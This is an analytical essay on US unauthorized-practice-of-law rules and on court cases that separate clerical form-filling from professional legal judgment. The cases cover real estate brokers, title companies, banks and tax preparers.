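# Where courts have drawn the line between clerical help and professional judgment

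## What unauthorized-practice law forbids

In the United States, anyone who does a lawyer's work for other people without a license commits the unauthorized practice of law, or UPL. The clearest example is appearing in court on another person's behalf. The hard cases concern helpers who worked outside the courtroom and often never claimed to be lawyers, such as real estate brokers, notaries, typists, tax preparers, software companies and, in a 2026 lawsuit, ChatGPT. In these cases, a court has to decide whether the helper did clerical work, which anyone may do, or exercised professional judgment. Professional judgment roughly means applying knowledge gained through training to one person's situation to choose what that person should do, though its exact limits are disputed.

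### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Every state has rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), though Talamante, in *We Can't All Be Lawyers... or Can We?*, noted in 1992 that they vary in form and enforcement. Legislatures write some as statutes, and state supreme courts write others as court rules or develop them case by case. The Florida Bar (2026) publishes a definition of UPL that covers any legal practice prohibited by Florida's statutes, court rules or decided cases, so a Floridian has to read the cases to learn what is forbidden.

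*Civil Justice at the Crossroads* (Green, 2023) recounts that New York's 1898 unauthorized-practice statute at first applied only to people who represented parties in certain courts or fraudulently passed themselves off as lawyers. In 1919 the state's highest court extended it to the business of drawing up legal papers.

In most states the supreme court has final authority over who may practice law. Judges claim this as an inherent power, which they trace to the English common law and the separation of powers. Barret (1972), in *Unauthorized Practice of Law*, describes how they extended that power to people who had never applied for a license. In a case against a bank, the Illinois Supreme Court argued that the power to admit lawyers would be worthless if the court could not stop everyone else from doing the same work. Barret lists a few exceptions, including New York and Maryland, where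 the courts accept that the legislature has final authority over admission to the bar.

A statute that loosens the rules may not survive in court. According to Talamante, Washington's legislature passed a law in 1979 allowing nonlawyers to draft and complete specified legal documents. Two years later, the state supreme court struck it down as an intrusion on the court's own jurisdiction. In 1983, the same court adopted a rule allowing laypeople who passed an exam to prepare the papers for certain real estate transactions.

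Enforcement is split among bar committees, bar counsel, committees of the state supreme court, attorneys general and local prosecutors, according to Rhode and Ricca (2014) in *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*. In nine jurisdictions, enforcement was inactive or nonexistent. A court can issue an injunction against the offender or punish the practice itself as contempt of court. Most states also make unauthorized practice a misdemeanor, and New York treats some violations as felonies. Some attorneys general can impose civil fines and freeze assets. Offenders can also be jailed. Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a typing service in Florida in the 1970s, went to jail, according to Green in *Why State Courts Should Authorize Nonlawyers to Practice Law*.

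Most offenders face milder consequences. In California, an isolated instance usually leads to a cease-and-desist letter, and repeated ones may lead to an action in Superior Court, according to the State Bar of California's *Recent UPL Violations*. The State Bar can also seize an offender's business, as it did in December 2025. The owner had advertised himself as an eviction lawyer with more than 41 years in practice, according to the Daily Journal's *State Bar seizes West Covina man's business for unauthorized practice of law* (2025).

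### Whom the rules protect

The official purpose of these laws is to protect the public. According to Barret, the law gives lawyers a monopoly so that clients will deal only with people of ability and character who are subject to judicial supervision. *New Frontiers* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2025) discusses a 1945 Supreme Court case in which Justice Robert Jackson similarly wrote that a state may license lawyers to guard people against "the untrustworthy, the incompetent, or the irresponsible." A lawyer has to pass an examination and can lose the license for misconduct, and most state bars run a fund that compensates clients whom a lawyer has wronged. A customer harmed by an unlicensed provider may have no such protection.

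Historians mostly tell a less flattering story. Engstrom and Knowlton (2026), in *Unauthorized Practice*, describe an early twentieth century in which nonlawyers drafted wills and deeds, settled injury claims and represented clients before government agencies. During the Depression, the organized bar campaigned to take that work back, and its leaders openly cited money as a reason. One warned in 1932 that lawyers faced eviction "from the banquet table"; another complained that the average New York City lawyer netted less than $3,000 a year while laymen took millions. The American Bar Association (ABA) set up a committee on unauthorized practice in 1930, and by 1938 more than 400 state and local bar associations had one too. Bar associations also signed agreements with accountants, bankers and realtors on which work each profession could do. Many dropped these agreements after the Justice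 Department began an antitrust investigation in the late 1970s.

A rule can be useful even if the people who pushed for it were self-interested, and there is some evidence on whether unlicensed helpers hurt their customers. The standard reference is Deborah Rhode's *Policing the Professional Monopoly* (1981), which surveyed enforcement across the fifty states using reports from the chairs of the bar committees responsible for it. For 1979, the chairs reported 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints. Only 27 of these, about 2 percent, came from a customer and involved a specific injury. Only 39 percent of the chairs reported any direct complaints from customers, and 21 percent reported complaints that involved a specific injury.

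The 2 percent figure, long used in arguments against the rules, calls for some caution because it counts only what reached the committees. After interviewing the chairman of Arizona's UPL committee, Talamante conceded that many consumers may not know how or where to complain. Some harm also surfaces late, as when a badly drawn will causes problems after the customer has died. The study does establish that injured customers were not driving enforcement.

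Rhode returned to the question with Lucy Ricca in 2013, getting answers from 47 enforcement bodies in 42 states and the District of Columbia. Of the bodies that could say where their complaints came from, 42 percent attributed at least half to lawyers, and only 26 percent attributed more than half to consumers. Sixty-nine percent of respondents could not recall a single serious injury in the past year. Nearly all of those who did recall one described immigration fraud, typically a client who paid a large sum and got nothing for it. Even so, 84 percent called unauthorized practice a threat to the public. The ethics counsel of the Virginia State Bar admitted that the bar had been unable to prove any harm from routine document preparation.

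Rhode and Ricca conclude that public harm plays a larger part in enforcement than it did in 1979. They may be right, but the two surveys are hard to compare because the main 1979 figure is a share of matters, while the 2013 figures are shares of officials, many of whom were estimating.

Other counts show a similar pattern in who complains. In 2002 the Arizona chapter of the Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that was fighting a proposed UPL rule, reviewed 378 complaints on file with the state bar. George McCarter, a New Jersey lawyer and another critic, gives the breakdown in FindLaw's *The ABA's Attack on "Unauthorized" Practice of Law and Consumer Choice*. Lawyers had filed 74 of the complaints, 123 were only copies of advertisements, and 11 came from consumers complaining about independent paralegals or document preparers. Another 25 concerned eight people whose conduct was already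 criminal under other laws. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) reported that judges and licensed lawyers filed more than 40 percent of that state's UPL complaints in 2025. The bar's general counsel took formal action in eight matters that year.

Complaint files contain little evidence about the quality of ordinary work that nobody complains about. To find such evidence, Engstrom and Knowlton reviewed nearly a century of research on nonlawyer providers. They conclude that specially trained nonlawyers can give competent legal help across many areas, and in some instances better help than lawyers give. This finding applies only to people trained in a particular kind of case.

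### What a provider may sell and what a lawyer may delegate

Arguments about the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) often confuse two questions. The first is what an unlicensed provider, which may be a person or a company, may sell directly to the public. The second is what a licensed lawyer may assign to a delegate while remaining responsible for the result.

The same work can be lawful for a delegate and unlawful for a provider. A paralegal may draft a divorce petition for a lawyer who checks it and answers for it. If the paralegal opens a shop and drafts an identical petition for a walk-in customer, most states would treat that as UPL. Rhode and Ricca cite *United States v. Johnson* (2003), in which a federal appeals court found that a paralegal firm offering criminal defense services was practicing law without authorization because no lawyer supervised it. An AI system can be in either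 position, depending on whether a company offers it to the public or a law firm uses it on a client's file.

The limits of delegation are less clear than the example suggests. The ABA's model rules require lawyers to supervise their assistants. In 1995, the New York City Bar Association went further, saying that paralegals may not handle any task requiring professional legal judgment and are therefore confined to "ministerial tasks." Read literally, this position would mean that supervision lets paralegals do almost nothing extra, since unlicensed people may already perform ministerial tasks for the public. English courts faced a similar problem in the *Mazur* litigation of 2025 and 2026.

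### Information and advice

Whether unlicensed providers may help someone often depends on whether they give legal information or legal advice. Information states the law generally, while advice applies it to a particular person's facts. If a state gives tenants ten days to answer an eviction suit, "A tenant has ten days to file an answer" is information, and "You received the papers on the 3rd, so file your answer by the 13th and tell the judge about the broken heating" is advice.

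Constitutional law supports the distinction to some degree. In his 1945 opinion, Jackson wrote that a state may license the practice of law as a vocation but not speeches to the public about the law. Courts today generally let publishers sell self-help books and forms, but they restrict personal help. Under the scrivener rule, an unlicensed person may write down what the customer dictates or chooses, but may not choose for the customer or give advice. Rhode and Ricca point out that this can leave little room to help, since a form-processing service may not tell a customer where and when to file the papers, or correct an obvious error in them. Unauthorized-practice rules also restrict what courthouse clerks can tell litigants.

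Telling the tenant when the ten-day deadline falls is advice because it applies to one person's case, but it takes no legal training beyond knowing the rule. Advising the tenant whether to raise the heating problem as a defense takes professional judgment, because the answer depends on what defenses the law accepts and what the tenant can prove. A court that bans all personalized help in order to protect professional judgment will therefore also ban a good deal of help that requires hardly any such judgment.

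### Why courts avoid a general definition

Courts that have tried to define the practice of law have defined it very broadly. The Mississippi Supreme Court in 1966 included "any exercise of intelligent choice" in advising someone about legal rights and duties. Arizona's high court in 1961 defined it as the acts that lawyers "customarily have carried on from day to day through the centuries." On their face, such definitions cover accountants, insurance agents and financial advisors, who cannot do their jobs without talking about law. Other courts declined to define it. A Rhode Island judge wrote in 1937 that a definition was "extremely difficult, if not unwise, to even attempt." The staff attorney of Arkansas's unauthorized-practice committee told Rhode and Ricca that the lack of a definition was no problem, because it gave the committee "leeway."

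A more principled reason for refusing appears in the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Cowern v. Nelson* (1940). Frederick Nelson was a real estate broker in St. Paul who for years had prepared deeds, leases, mortgages and contracts, sometimes for a fee. He admitted choosing the form, judging whether it suited the transaction and advising the parties on its legal effect. Two officers of bar committees on the practice of law sued him, and the trial court ordered him to stop. Nelson relied on a 1931 statute that let brokers draw up the papers for their own transactions, with or without charge.

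Justice Loring wrote that the line between what is and is not the practice of law "cannot be drawn with precision." He thought there was a region between the two where nonlawyers may properly do much of what lawyers do every day, and that it included ordinary conveyancing. The court therefore considered how a ban would affect the public, and judged that the rare defective deed did less harm than the inconvenience of calling in a lawyer for every simple sale. It let brokers draw the papers for their own deals as a courtesy to the legislature, without conceding that the legislature had the power to decide the matter. It refused to let them charge for this work and left the rest of the injunction in place.

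That is a sensible way to decide Nelson's case, but it gives little guidance for later cases. The exemption depends on the court's estimate of how often simple deeds go wrong, and the opinion cites no figures. The ban on fees is odder still, because preparing a deed takes the same amount of judgment whether or not the broker charges for it.

In 2002, an ABA task force drafted a more general model definition, under which practicing law meant applying "legal principles and judgment" to a person's circumstances or objectives where that requires "the knowledge and skill of a person trained in the law." The draft presumed that people were practicing law if, on behalf of another, they gave advice about legal rights, selected or completed legal documents, negotiated legal rights, or represented a person before a court or similar body. Payment was irrelevant. The draft also permitted nonlawyers to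 provide services under a lawyer's supervision, "whether or not they constitute the practice of law," so a lawyer's ability to delegate a task did not depend on whether it met the definition.

In the FindLaw article, McCarter asked whether "trained in the law" meant three years of law school or a business law course at a vocational school. He also noted that the task force had not said whether or how anyone could rebut the presumptions. The definition is circular, as are several of the courts' own tests, because nobody can apply it without already knowing which tasks need a lawyer's training. In December 2002, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission sent the ABA written objections on more practical grounds. The acting head of the department's antitrust division warned that people who would not otherwise pay for a lawyer would have to, and that legal fees were likely to rise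 without competition from nonlawyers.

The draft did not become a national definition. A decade later, the version of the ABA's model rules that Rhode and Ricca quote still left each jurisdiction to define the practice of law. The rules added only that, "whatever the definition," limiting the work to members of the bar protects the public.

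## Filling in deeds and mortgages, 1919 to 2003

Much of the law on clerical help comes from disputes over people who filled in property papers for others. The task changed little between 1919 and 2003. A customer described a deal, and someone without a law license entered the names, price and terms on a printed form. Courts disagreed about whether this required professional judgment and whether it mattered that the helper charged a fee.

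### Two sales in Brooklyn

Henry Alfani ran a real estate and insurance business from his house in Brooklyn, where he also drew up deeds, mortgages, contracts and wills. The sign outside offered "redaction of all legal papers." In December 1917 two state investigators came in, posing as the seller and buyer of a soda-water stand to be paid for in installments. Alfani advised them to use a bill of sale, which transfers ownership of goods, and to have the buyer give the seller a chattel mortgage, which makes the goods security for the unpaid price. He explained where to file the mortgage and what would happen if the buyer stopped paying. Then he prepared both papers and charged $4. One of the men asked whether he could come back if he needed legal advice, and Alfani said yes.

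The trial court convicted Alfani, but an appeals court threw out the conviction. In *People v. Alfani*, the New York Court of Appeals (1919), the state's highest court, restored it. Judge Crane wrote that practicing law meant doing, as a business, the work that lawyers in New York commonly did. He thought clients needed more protection in an office than in a courtroom, where a judge can catch a mistake. He said a person could "probably" ask a friend or neighbor for help. Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the statute covered only work in the courts it named. The majority relied on the words "or in any other manner," which are still in the New York Judiciary Law's *Practicing or appearing as attorney-at-law without being admitted and registered*.

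At the same time, the New York Court of Appeals decided a nearly identical case, *People v. Title Guarantee & Trust Co.* (1919). According to Green, the Brooklyn Bar Association had sent a detective and another man to a title insurance company, again posing as buyer and seller, this time of a store. They asked for a bill of sale and a chattel mortgage. An employee filled in printed forms in pencil, a stenographer made the final copies, and the company charged a fee. The court overturned the conviction. Chief Judge Hiscock stressed that the company had followed the customer's "specific direction" and given no advice. Laymen all over the state had long drawn such papers for pay, and he thought the legislature would have said so clearly if it had meant to make that a crime.

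Hiscock's reasoning is an early form of the scrivener rule, which lets a helper record the customer's choices but not make them. Both cases involved the same kind of papers, but the title company's visitors named the papers they wanted, while Alfani's visitors described a deal and let him decide which papers it required. Hiscock also cited Alfani's practice of offering such work to the public.

The scrivener rule is fairly easy to apply when a customer knows what to ask for. But a shopkeeper who has never heard of a chattel mortgage cannot dictate one, so the rule gives the least help to customers who don't know which document they need. Hiscock's more general test was whether the law had committed a task to the "exclusive charge of attorneys." That test is circular, and he had to rely on custom to reach an answer.

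### Judge Pound's objection

Judge Pound also voted in the title company's favor, but he rejected the idea that some papers are too simple to count as legal work. Complex papers are simple to an expert, he wrote in the *Title Guarantee* case, and "the simplest often trouble the inexperienced." He also doubted that a company could avoid giving advice by keeping quiet. If its lawyers had approved the blank form, the company tacitly advised the customer, by filling it in, that the form was good enough for the purpose.

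Three judges dissented. In a memorandum by Judge Cardozo, they accepted Pound's view of what legal services are and would have upheld the conviction. Pound and the dissenters, four of the seven judges, therefore thought that a company that regularly filled in such forms for the public would be doing legal work, so the scrivener rule had less support on the court than the result suggests.

Pound preferred to ask whether drawing up legal papers was "ancillary to the daily business of the actor," as when a broker prepares a lease in a deal he is handling, or was the business itself. This incidental test allows legal work that is a minor part of another lawful business. Under it, the title company could draw up papers for property it was insuring but could not make a business of drawing them for everyone who asked. Pound voted to overturn the conviction because the evidence showed only an isolated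 act. In another case against the company, *People v. Title Guarantee & Trust Co.* (1920), Justice Putnam applied the test to a sale contract, a deed and a mortgage that the company had prepared while insuring a title. He thought that such a sale contract could hardly fall outside the company's business.

The incidental test avoids the problem of sorting papers by difficulty, but it has no obvious connection with competence. In *Alfani* the prosecution conceded that country people often drew papers for their neighbors, on the side and partly out of friendship. Green points out that the prosecution never explained why these people would do the job better than a notary who did it every day.

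### Missouri's rules for brokers

C. L. Criger, a licensed real estate broker in Kansas City, prepared deeds, mortgages, leases and contracts for his customers. He admitted that he questioned the parties, read the summary of the property's title, selected the forms and filled them in as he judged proper. State bar officials asked the Missouri Supreme Court to stop him and hold him in contempt.

Judge Hyde (1952) answered Pound in *Hulse v. Criger*. Borrowing from a Massachusetts opinion, he wrote that the difference between simple and complex papers can be real even if it is one of degree. County offices across Missouri gave out standard deed forms, and completing one for a usual sale took "only ordinary intelligence rather than legal training." Hyde also reasoned that because a broker usually gets paid when the deal closes, getting the papers signed is part of his business. For the same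 reason, he cannot give the parties disinterested advice.

The court let brokers complete standard contracts, deeds, mortgages and short leases in deals they were handling, if a lawyer had prepared or approved the form. Brokers could not advise anyone about a document's legal effect or draft unusual terms, such as a life estate, which gives someone a property only for a lifetime. They also could not prepare papers for other people's deals or charge separately for the work. Criger had broken these rules, but the court fined him only one dollar because he had been frank with the bar and no Missouri court had decided the question before.

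These rules leave the choice of form unresolved. Hyde let brokers use either a warranty deed, in which the seller guarantees good title, or a quitclaim deed, which transfers only whatever interest the seller has. A buyer who accepts a quitclaim deed from someone with no interest in the property gets nothing and may have no claim against the seller under the deed. Choosing between the two for a customer means applying legal knowledge to that customer's situation, which is professional judgment even if the knowledge is easy to learn. Hyde thought that Criger's habit of questioning the parties and then selecting a form came close to legal advice, but he did not explain how a broker could pick the right deed without doing something similar.

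The rules reduce how much judgment the broker needs. A lawyer decides in advance what the standard deed should contain, and the broker only has to recognize an ordinary sale and enter the facts. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission still draws roughly the same line. Its *What is the "Unauthorized Practice of Law"?* allows brokers to fill in blanks in a printed contract, usually with dates or dollar amounts, but not to write special provisions.

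Even recognizing an ordinary sale may be difficult. The state of Washington also limits brokers to simple transactions, and Washington Realtors (2021), the brokers' own association, calls that condition "laughable" to anyone who has handled even one sale, though it concedes that some transactions are less simple than others. Its complaint supports Pound, but the association has an interest in loosening the rules.

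Missouri later extended Hyde's approach to escrow companies, which handle the papers and money when a sale closes. In the Supreme Court of Missouri's *In re First Escrow, Inc.* (1992), a court-appointed master described their form-filling as a clerical service. Under the limits that followed from the case, according to an annotation in the Missouri Revised Statutes (2023), escrow companies may not complete any document that requires "judgment or discretion," including leases. Brokers, however, may complete short-term leases in their own deals. A lease requires the same judgment whoever fills it in, so the two are treated differently because of the business each is in.

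### Arizona's ban and the vote of 1962

The Arizona Supreme Court refused to treat filling in deeds and mortgages as clerical work. In *State Bar of Arizona v. Arizona Land Title & Trust Co.* (1961), Justice Lockwood wrote that a title company employee who fills in a form "obviously exercises his own discretion" about which form to use and what to put in the blanks.

She also described how employees tried to obey the scrivener rule. Witnesses from the title companies testified that they prepared papers while carefully avoiding any discussion of what customers wanted to achieve or what their legal rights were. A lawyer would have asked about both first. Lockwood took this as a reason to ban the practice, but it is also a problem for the scrivener rule, because a helper who is afraid of giving advice may stop asking the questions that would uncover a mistake.

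Lockwood also rejected the incidental test, as Minnesota's high court had done in a 1951 case about a tax preparer. The companies argued that they had followed the custom for years and that nobody had shown any harm. She compared this to concluding that driving through red lights had become lawful because someone had done it for years without a serious accident. She also dismissed the argument that the companies charged no specific fee, since a lawyer who represents a poor client for free is still practicing law. Her decree barred title companies from preparing dozens of listed papers, including deeds, mortgages, easements and sale contracts, and put real estate brokers under the same limits.

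Lockwood had written that the legislature could not override the court's power to decide who may practice law, so an ordinary statute might not have helped the brokers. They proposed an amendment to the state constitution instead. The text, which Adler prints in *Are Real Estate Agents Entitled to Practice a Little Law?*, allowed licensed brokers and salespeople to "fill out and complete without charge" all the papers related to deals they were handling, including deeds, mortgages and leases. The State Bar objected that the constitution should not be used to give one group "special rights and privileges." Voters passed the amendment on November 6, 1962.

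The vote reversed the decision only for real estate agents, because the amendment did not mention title companies. It also did not refute Lockwood's main point. Choosing a form may well take discretion, but Arizona's voters decided that a licensed agent could exercise it. Colorado's supreme court had openly made the same compromise in 1957, when it held that brokers who filled in these forms were practicing law but declined to stop them. According to *Contract and Conveyance Documents*, brokers could fill in eight classes of approved forms, only in their own deals and with no charge beyond the usual commission.

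### The contract and the deed in Illinois

In 1942 a joint committee of lawyers and realtors agreed that brokers could use standard forms approved by the local bar association and real estate board. The Chicago Bar Association soon attacked the agreement, according to Adler. It later sued Quinlan and Tyson, a brokerage firm with 50 or 60 employees that prepared contracts, deeds and other papers for its customers. Lawyers had drawn the forms, and the firm charged nothing beyond its commission. The trial court let the firm fill in offers and sale contracts but barred the other work, and an appeals court then barred all of it.

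In *Chicago Bar Ass'n v. Quinlan & Tyson, Inc.* (1966), the Illinois Supreme Court restored the trial court's compromise. The court reasoned in an unsigned opinion that a seller hires a broker to find a buyer who accepts the seller's terms, and that the signed contract records that the broker has done so. The deed usually comes later, after the buyer's lawyer has examined the title, so preparing it is not part of the broker's job.

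This appears to be the incidental test, confined to one document. But the court also held that custom, convenience and the absence of a separate fee could not make legal work lawful for a broker, because lawfulness depends on the character of the act. It explained why simplicity was not enough either with the example of a pharmacist, who may be able to treat many simple ailments but would need medical training to recognize which ones are simple.

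This improves on Pound's objection because it holds even when the form is easy to complete. If a man wants to sell a house that he still owns jointly with a former wife, anyone can type his name on the deed, but a lawyer is more likely to ask who else owns the house.

But the same reasoning applies to the sale contract. In his dissent, Justice Underwood called it "somewhat anomalous" to let brokers prepare the controlling agreement but not the papers it controls. The contract fixes the parties' rights, and its terms can change the taxes they and their heirs will owe. The parties are already bound by the time a lawyer prepares the deed. Hyde had observed in Missouri that deeds were less complicated than sale contracts. If the aim is to protect people where a mistake would harm them most, the Illinois court put its line in the wrong place, and the line makes better sense as a description of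 where a broker's job ends.

### The $400 fee in Michigan

In 1997 Paul and Theresa Dressel borrowed money from Ameribank, secured by a mortgage on their home. The bank completed a standard mortgage form and charged them $400 for "document preparation." The Dressels sued, arguing that charging for this work made it the unauthorized practice of law, and the case became a class action.

The lower courts disagreed. Judge Dennis Kolenda ruled for the bank because ordinary leases, mortgages and deeds had become so standardized that completing them took no legal training. Michigan's court of appeals reversed him because of the fee, holding that an interested party practices law when it charges separately for preparing legal documents. It also found the fee excessive under state credit law, so the bank had also violated Michigan's banking and consumer protection statutes.

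Justice Kelly (2003), in *Dressel v. Ameribank*, reinstated Kolenda's ruling. She held that people practice law when they counsel or assist someone in matters that require "legal discretion and profound legal knowledge," disagreeing with earlier Michigan decisions that had called a lasting definition impossible. The bank's employees had completed a form that the federal government had compiled and that anyone could get. They had not drafted the mortgage or advised the Dressels on whether it was valid or the loan was wise. The bank had therefore acted as an "amanuensis," a kind of secretary.

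Kelly had decided that completing the form was not legal work, and she wrote that charging for a nonlegal service does not "transmogrify" it into the practice of law. The Dressels cited two earlier Michigan opinions that had discussed fees, but the court had not decided either case on that basis, so Kelly did not treat those remarks as binding. In one of them, the court had stopped a broker because he advised people about the legal effect of a document.

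Kelly was right that a fee cannot show how much judgment a task takes, but under the incidental test it helps to show which business someone is in. In Missouri, Hyde had thought that separate charges shifted the emphasis from selling property to drafting documents. This evidence is weak, though, because a broker can recover the cost of drafting through the commission. The National Association of Realtors' *Bray v. Brooks* describes a later Missouri case in which the sellers argued that a broker who made no separate charge for legal work could still have received something of value for it. Paying $400 to have someone complete a publicly available form may be a bad bargain, but consumer law can deal with excessive prices without treating the work as law practice.

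Missouri's courts reached the opposite result. In *Eisel v. Midwest BankCentre* (2007), the Supreme Court of Missouri upheld triple damages against a bank that had charged borrowers a document preparation fee. The bank's employees had completed pre-printed forms for two loans made in 2001. In 2005, before the ruling, the legislature had enacted a section of the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Chapter 484* (2023), which provides that charging a fee to complete residential loan documents is not unauthorized practice.

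Kelly's comparison of the bank to a secretary is less convincing than her treatment of the fee. A secretary takes dictation, but Ameribank prepared the papers for a loan it was making. A simpler defense would have been that a lender, as a party to the mortgage, may prepare its own documents. Even Lockwood, who barred title companies from nearly everything else, accepted that lenders could do this. Michigan's court of appeals had rejected Ameribank's version of this defense, and Kelly did not revive it.

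Justice Weaver agreed that the bank should win but objected to the new definition. In her *Dressel* concurrence, she wrote that whether a task requires profound legal knowledge is "as open-ended an inquiry" as whether it is the practice of law. She preferred to keep deciding case by case. Still, Kelly's definition is hard to meet, because a task must require both discretion and profound legal knowledge. Alfani used discretion when he recommended a chattel mortgage for the soda-water stand, but the knowledge he needed was hardly profound. Under the wording alone, he might have won in Michigan. But Kelly also approved of earlier rulings against people who advised others about the legal effect of documents, and under those Alfani would probably have lost again.

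## The tax preparer in Gardner v. Conway, 1951

A tax return is a printed form, like a standard deed, but the person filling it in often has to settle a legal question before writing down a number. In a 1951 case about a tax preparer, Minnesota's highest court replaced the incidental test with one based on the difficulty of the legal question.

### Five questions about a truck farm

James Conway had a grade-school education. He had sold insurance, run a collection agency and managed credit for a hardware company before spending three years as a federal deputy tax collector. He then set up as a public accountant. He advertised in newspapers as an "Income Tax Expert" and used the title "Tax Consultant" on his business card, which also mentioned his old government job.

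In March 1948 a man who gave his name as George Heinl came to Conway's office. He said that he ran a truck farm, which grows vegetables for market, and that he needed help with his income tax return. He was really Cecil Germain, a private investigator working for lawyers on a committee of the Ramsey County Bar Association. Conway prepared the return for a fee and answered five questions along the way:

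- Was Heinl in partnership with his wife? She had paid half the purchase price, helped with the work and took half the profits, but he alone controlled the farm.
- Could he claim a tax exemption for her, although they had never had a wedding and relied on a common-law marriage?
- Should the two of them file separate returns?
- Could he deduct money spent on improving the farm's buildings?
- Could he deduct the loss of produce to frost and then a flood?

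The lawyers asked a court to stop Conway and hold him in contempt. He objected that the taxpayer was invented and that nobody had meant to file the return. In *Gardner v. Conway* (1951), Justice Matson of the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this argument because the investigator had only given Conway a chance to do what he regularly did for customers. Four accountants' organizations and two bar associations filed briefs, since the ruling would affect far more people than Conway. The opinion does not include Conway's answers to the five questions.

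### What was wrong with the incidental test

Conway mainly argued that anyone may prepare a tax return and that he had dealt with the legal questions only because the return required it. This defense might have succeeded under the incidental test.

Matson began with the usual reason for licensing lawyers, which is to protect the public by requiring ability, character and supervision by the courts. A bad answer to a hard legal question harms a customer just as much when the adviser's main business is something else. Matson gave the example of a real estate broker who studies a property's ownership records and offers an opinion on whether the title is good. He also imagined a lawyer in an injury suit who diagnoses the client's injuries. That lawyer would be practicing medicine, he reasoned, even though the diagnosis was incidental to the lawsuit.

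He kept the incidental test only in what he called a negative sense. If legal services are someone's main business, that person is practicing law even when the work is elementary. Only people with another regular occupation can argue that the legal part was easy. A typist who did nothing but complete legal papers for customers would therefore lose no matter how simple the papers were.

This is hard to reconcile with Matson's own reasoning. If a helper's main business has little to do with how much protection the customer needs, doing simple legal work all day should not count against the helper.

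### The difficult-question test

The test Matson adopted instead, the difficult-question test, applies to a layman whose main business is something other than law. He practices law if, as a regular part of his work, he resolves legal questions for another person who has asked and paid him to do so, and the questions are difficult or doubtful enough that protecting the public reasonably demands "a trained legal mind." He can resolve a question by giving advice or by taking action for the customer, so a preparer probably cannot avoid the rule by entering the answer on the form without saying anything to the customer.

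Conway clearly met every condition but the last, which comes close to restating the problem. Matson tried to make that condition more definite by judging difficulty from the standpoint of "a reasonably intelligent layman who is reasonably familiar with similar transactions," regardless of how hard a lawyer would find the question.

Matson gave no separate reason for choosing this standard, but it follows from his emphasis on protecting the public. Judge Pound had pointed out in 1919 that complex legal papers are simple to an expert. If courts measured difficulty by what lawyers find hard, laymen could take on any question that lawyers had learned to answer easily, even if laymen regularly got it wrong. The requirement of familiarity keeps the standard from restricting laymen too much. Someone who has never seen a tax return may find all of it difficult, and Matson did not want to send every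 such person to a lawyer.

Matson also wanted judges to apply the test with common sense. He quoted a writer in the American Bar Association's journal who had mocked broader definitions of law practice. The writer said that under a ban on all legal advice by nonlawyers, only a lawyer could tell a man whether he may write "Please do not open until Christmas" on a parcel. Matson accepted that accountants could go on preparing returns, but they had to leave difficult or doubtful legal questions to lawyers.

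Conway's advertising also counted against him. Matson held that a layman, even an accountant, may not call himself a tax consultant or tax expert, or use any similar phrase implying that he knows tax law. Yet he had also written that an accountant must have a workable knowledge of the law in his field.

### Applying the test to the farm

The court held that preparing the return was not in itself law practice, but that Conway's resolution of difficult legal questions, "taken as a whole," was. It singled out only the partnership question, whose answer it said "obviously required legal training." It also noted that the taxpayer's legal status was not already known. It did not rule on the other four questions separately or say whether one difficult question would have been enough.

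The questions probably differ in difficulty. The partnership question looks difficult even for an experienced preparer. The wife's share of the money, work and profits points toward a partnership, while the husband's exclusive control points against one, and filling in returns does not teach anyone how to weigh these facts under the law.

The exemption and the choice between joint and separate returns both depended on whether the couple were legally married. That is a question of family law, and preparers get little practice with it because most customers know whether they are married. Once someone had settled it, the rest would have been largely arithmetic, since a preparer can work out the tax both ways and compare.

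The two deductions seem easier. Preparers who work for farmers or landlords regularly distinguish repairs, which owners can usually deduct at once, from lasting improvements, which they usually deduct over several years. These preparers probably also know how to treat a crop lost to bad weather. Either question could become hard on unusual facts, but the opinion mentions none. If Heinl had been clearly married and had owned the farm alone, Conway could probably have lawfully prepared a return with both deductions.

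Even these answers depend on how much experience the imaginary layman has, which Matson did not specify. A farmer who has filed his own return for ten years and a preparer who has completed a thousand returns are both reasonably familiar with similar transactions, but the preparer would find many more questions easy. Conway had worked for the tax collector, so a standard based on people like him would have been fairly generous.

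### Can a preparer tell that a question is hard?

Matson admitted that critics could call his test uncertain, but replied that any rule meant to serve the public welfare in a changing society will vary with the facts. This answer works better for judges than for preparers, because a judge decides whether a question was difficult after hearing both sides, while a preparer has to decide before answering and may be in contempt of court if he guesses wrong.

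Recognizing a hard question is often easier than answering it, so a preparer can sometimes spot one without knowing the answer. When a customer says that he has a wife but never had a wedding, for example, the preparer can see that something is unusual and send him to a lawyer.

Cases are harder when the preparer has missed part of the problem. A New York court had described this danger three years before *Gardner*, in a case about an accountant named Bercu. New York City claimed sales and use taxes from Croft Steel Products for 1935 to 1937. The company made large profits in 1943 and expected to pay at least 80 percent of them in federal tax, so it wanted to settle with the city that year if it could deduct the payment. Its regular accountant, who was also a lawyer, said the deduction belonged to the earlier years. The company's president then consulted Bercu, who read at least 20 decisions,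 found a 1941 Treasury ruling he thought allowed the deduction, and sent a bill for $500.

Bercu sued for his fee and lost, because the court considered what he had done legal work. The New York County Lawyers Association then used his testimony from that suit to have him punished for contempt. It argued that he had researched only the sales tax, although the city's claims also involved a use tax, which the law treated differently. In the New York Appellate Division's *In re New York County Lawyers Ass'n* (1948), Presiding Justice Peck doubted that Bercu had recognized every part of the problem and asked whether anyone without general legal training could, but he declined to decide whether the advice was right.

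This is a serious objection to the difficult-question test. An accountant who overlooks the use tax will think the question is easier than it is, so he will feel free to answer it when the customer most needs a lawyer.

Peck instead allowed accountants to answer legal questions that came up while they were auditing a company's books or preparing its return, but not to sell advice on a legal question by itself. Bercu had done no other work for Croft, so the court fined him $50 and barred him from giving such advice. One of the five judges dissented, and the state's highest court later affirmed the decision without an opinion.

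Peck conceded that an accountant could lawfully answer "precisely the same question" in one setting but not in another. He accepted this inconsistency because he wanted a rule that courts could administer, and they could not examine in every case whether a particular accountant knew enough law. He also did not want to make ordinary taxpayers hire a lawyer to get a return done. He saw less reason to spare a company that expense once it had gone beyond its regular accountant to an outside consultant.

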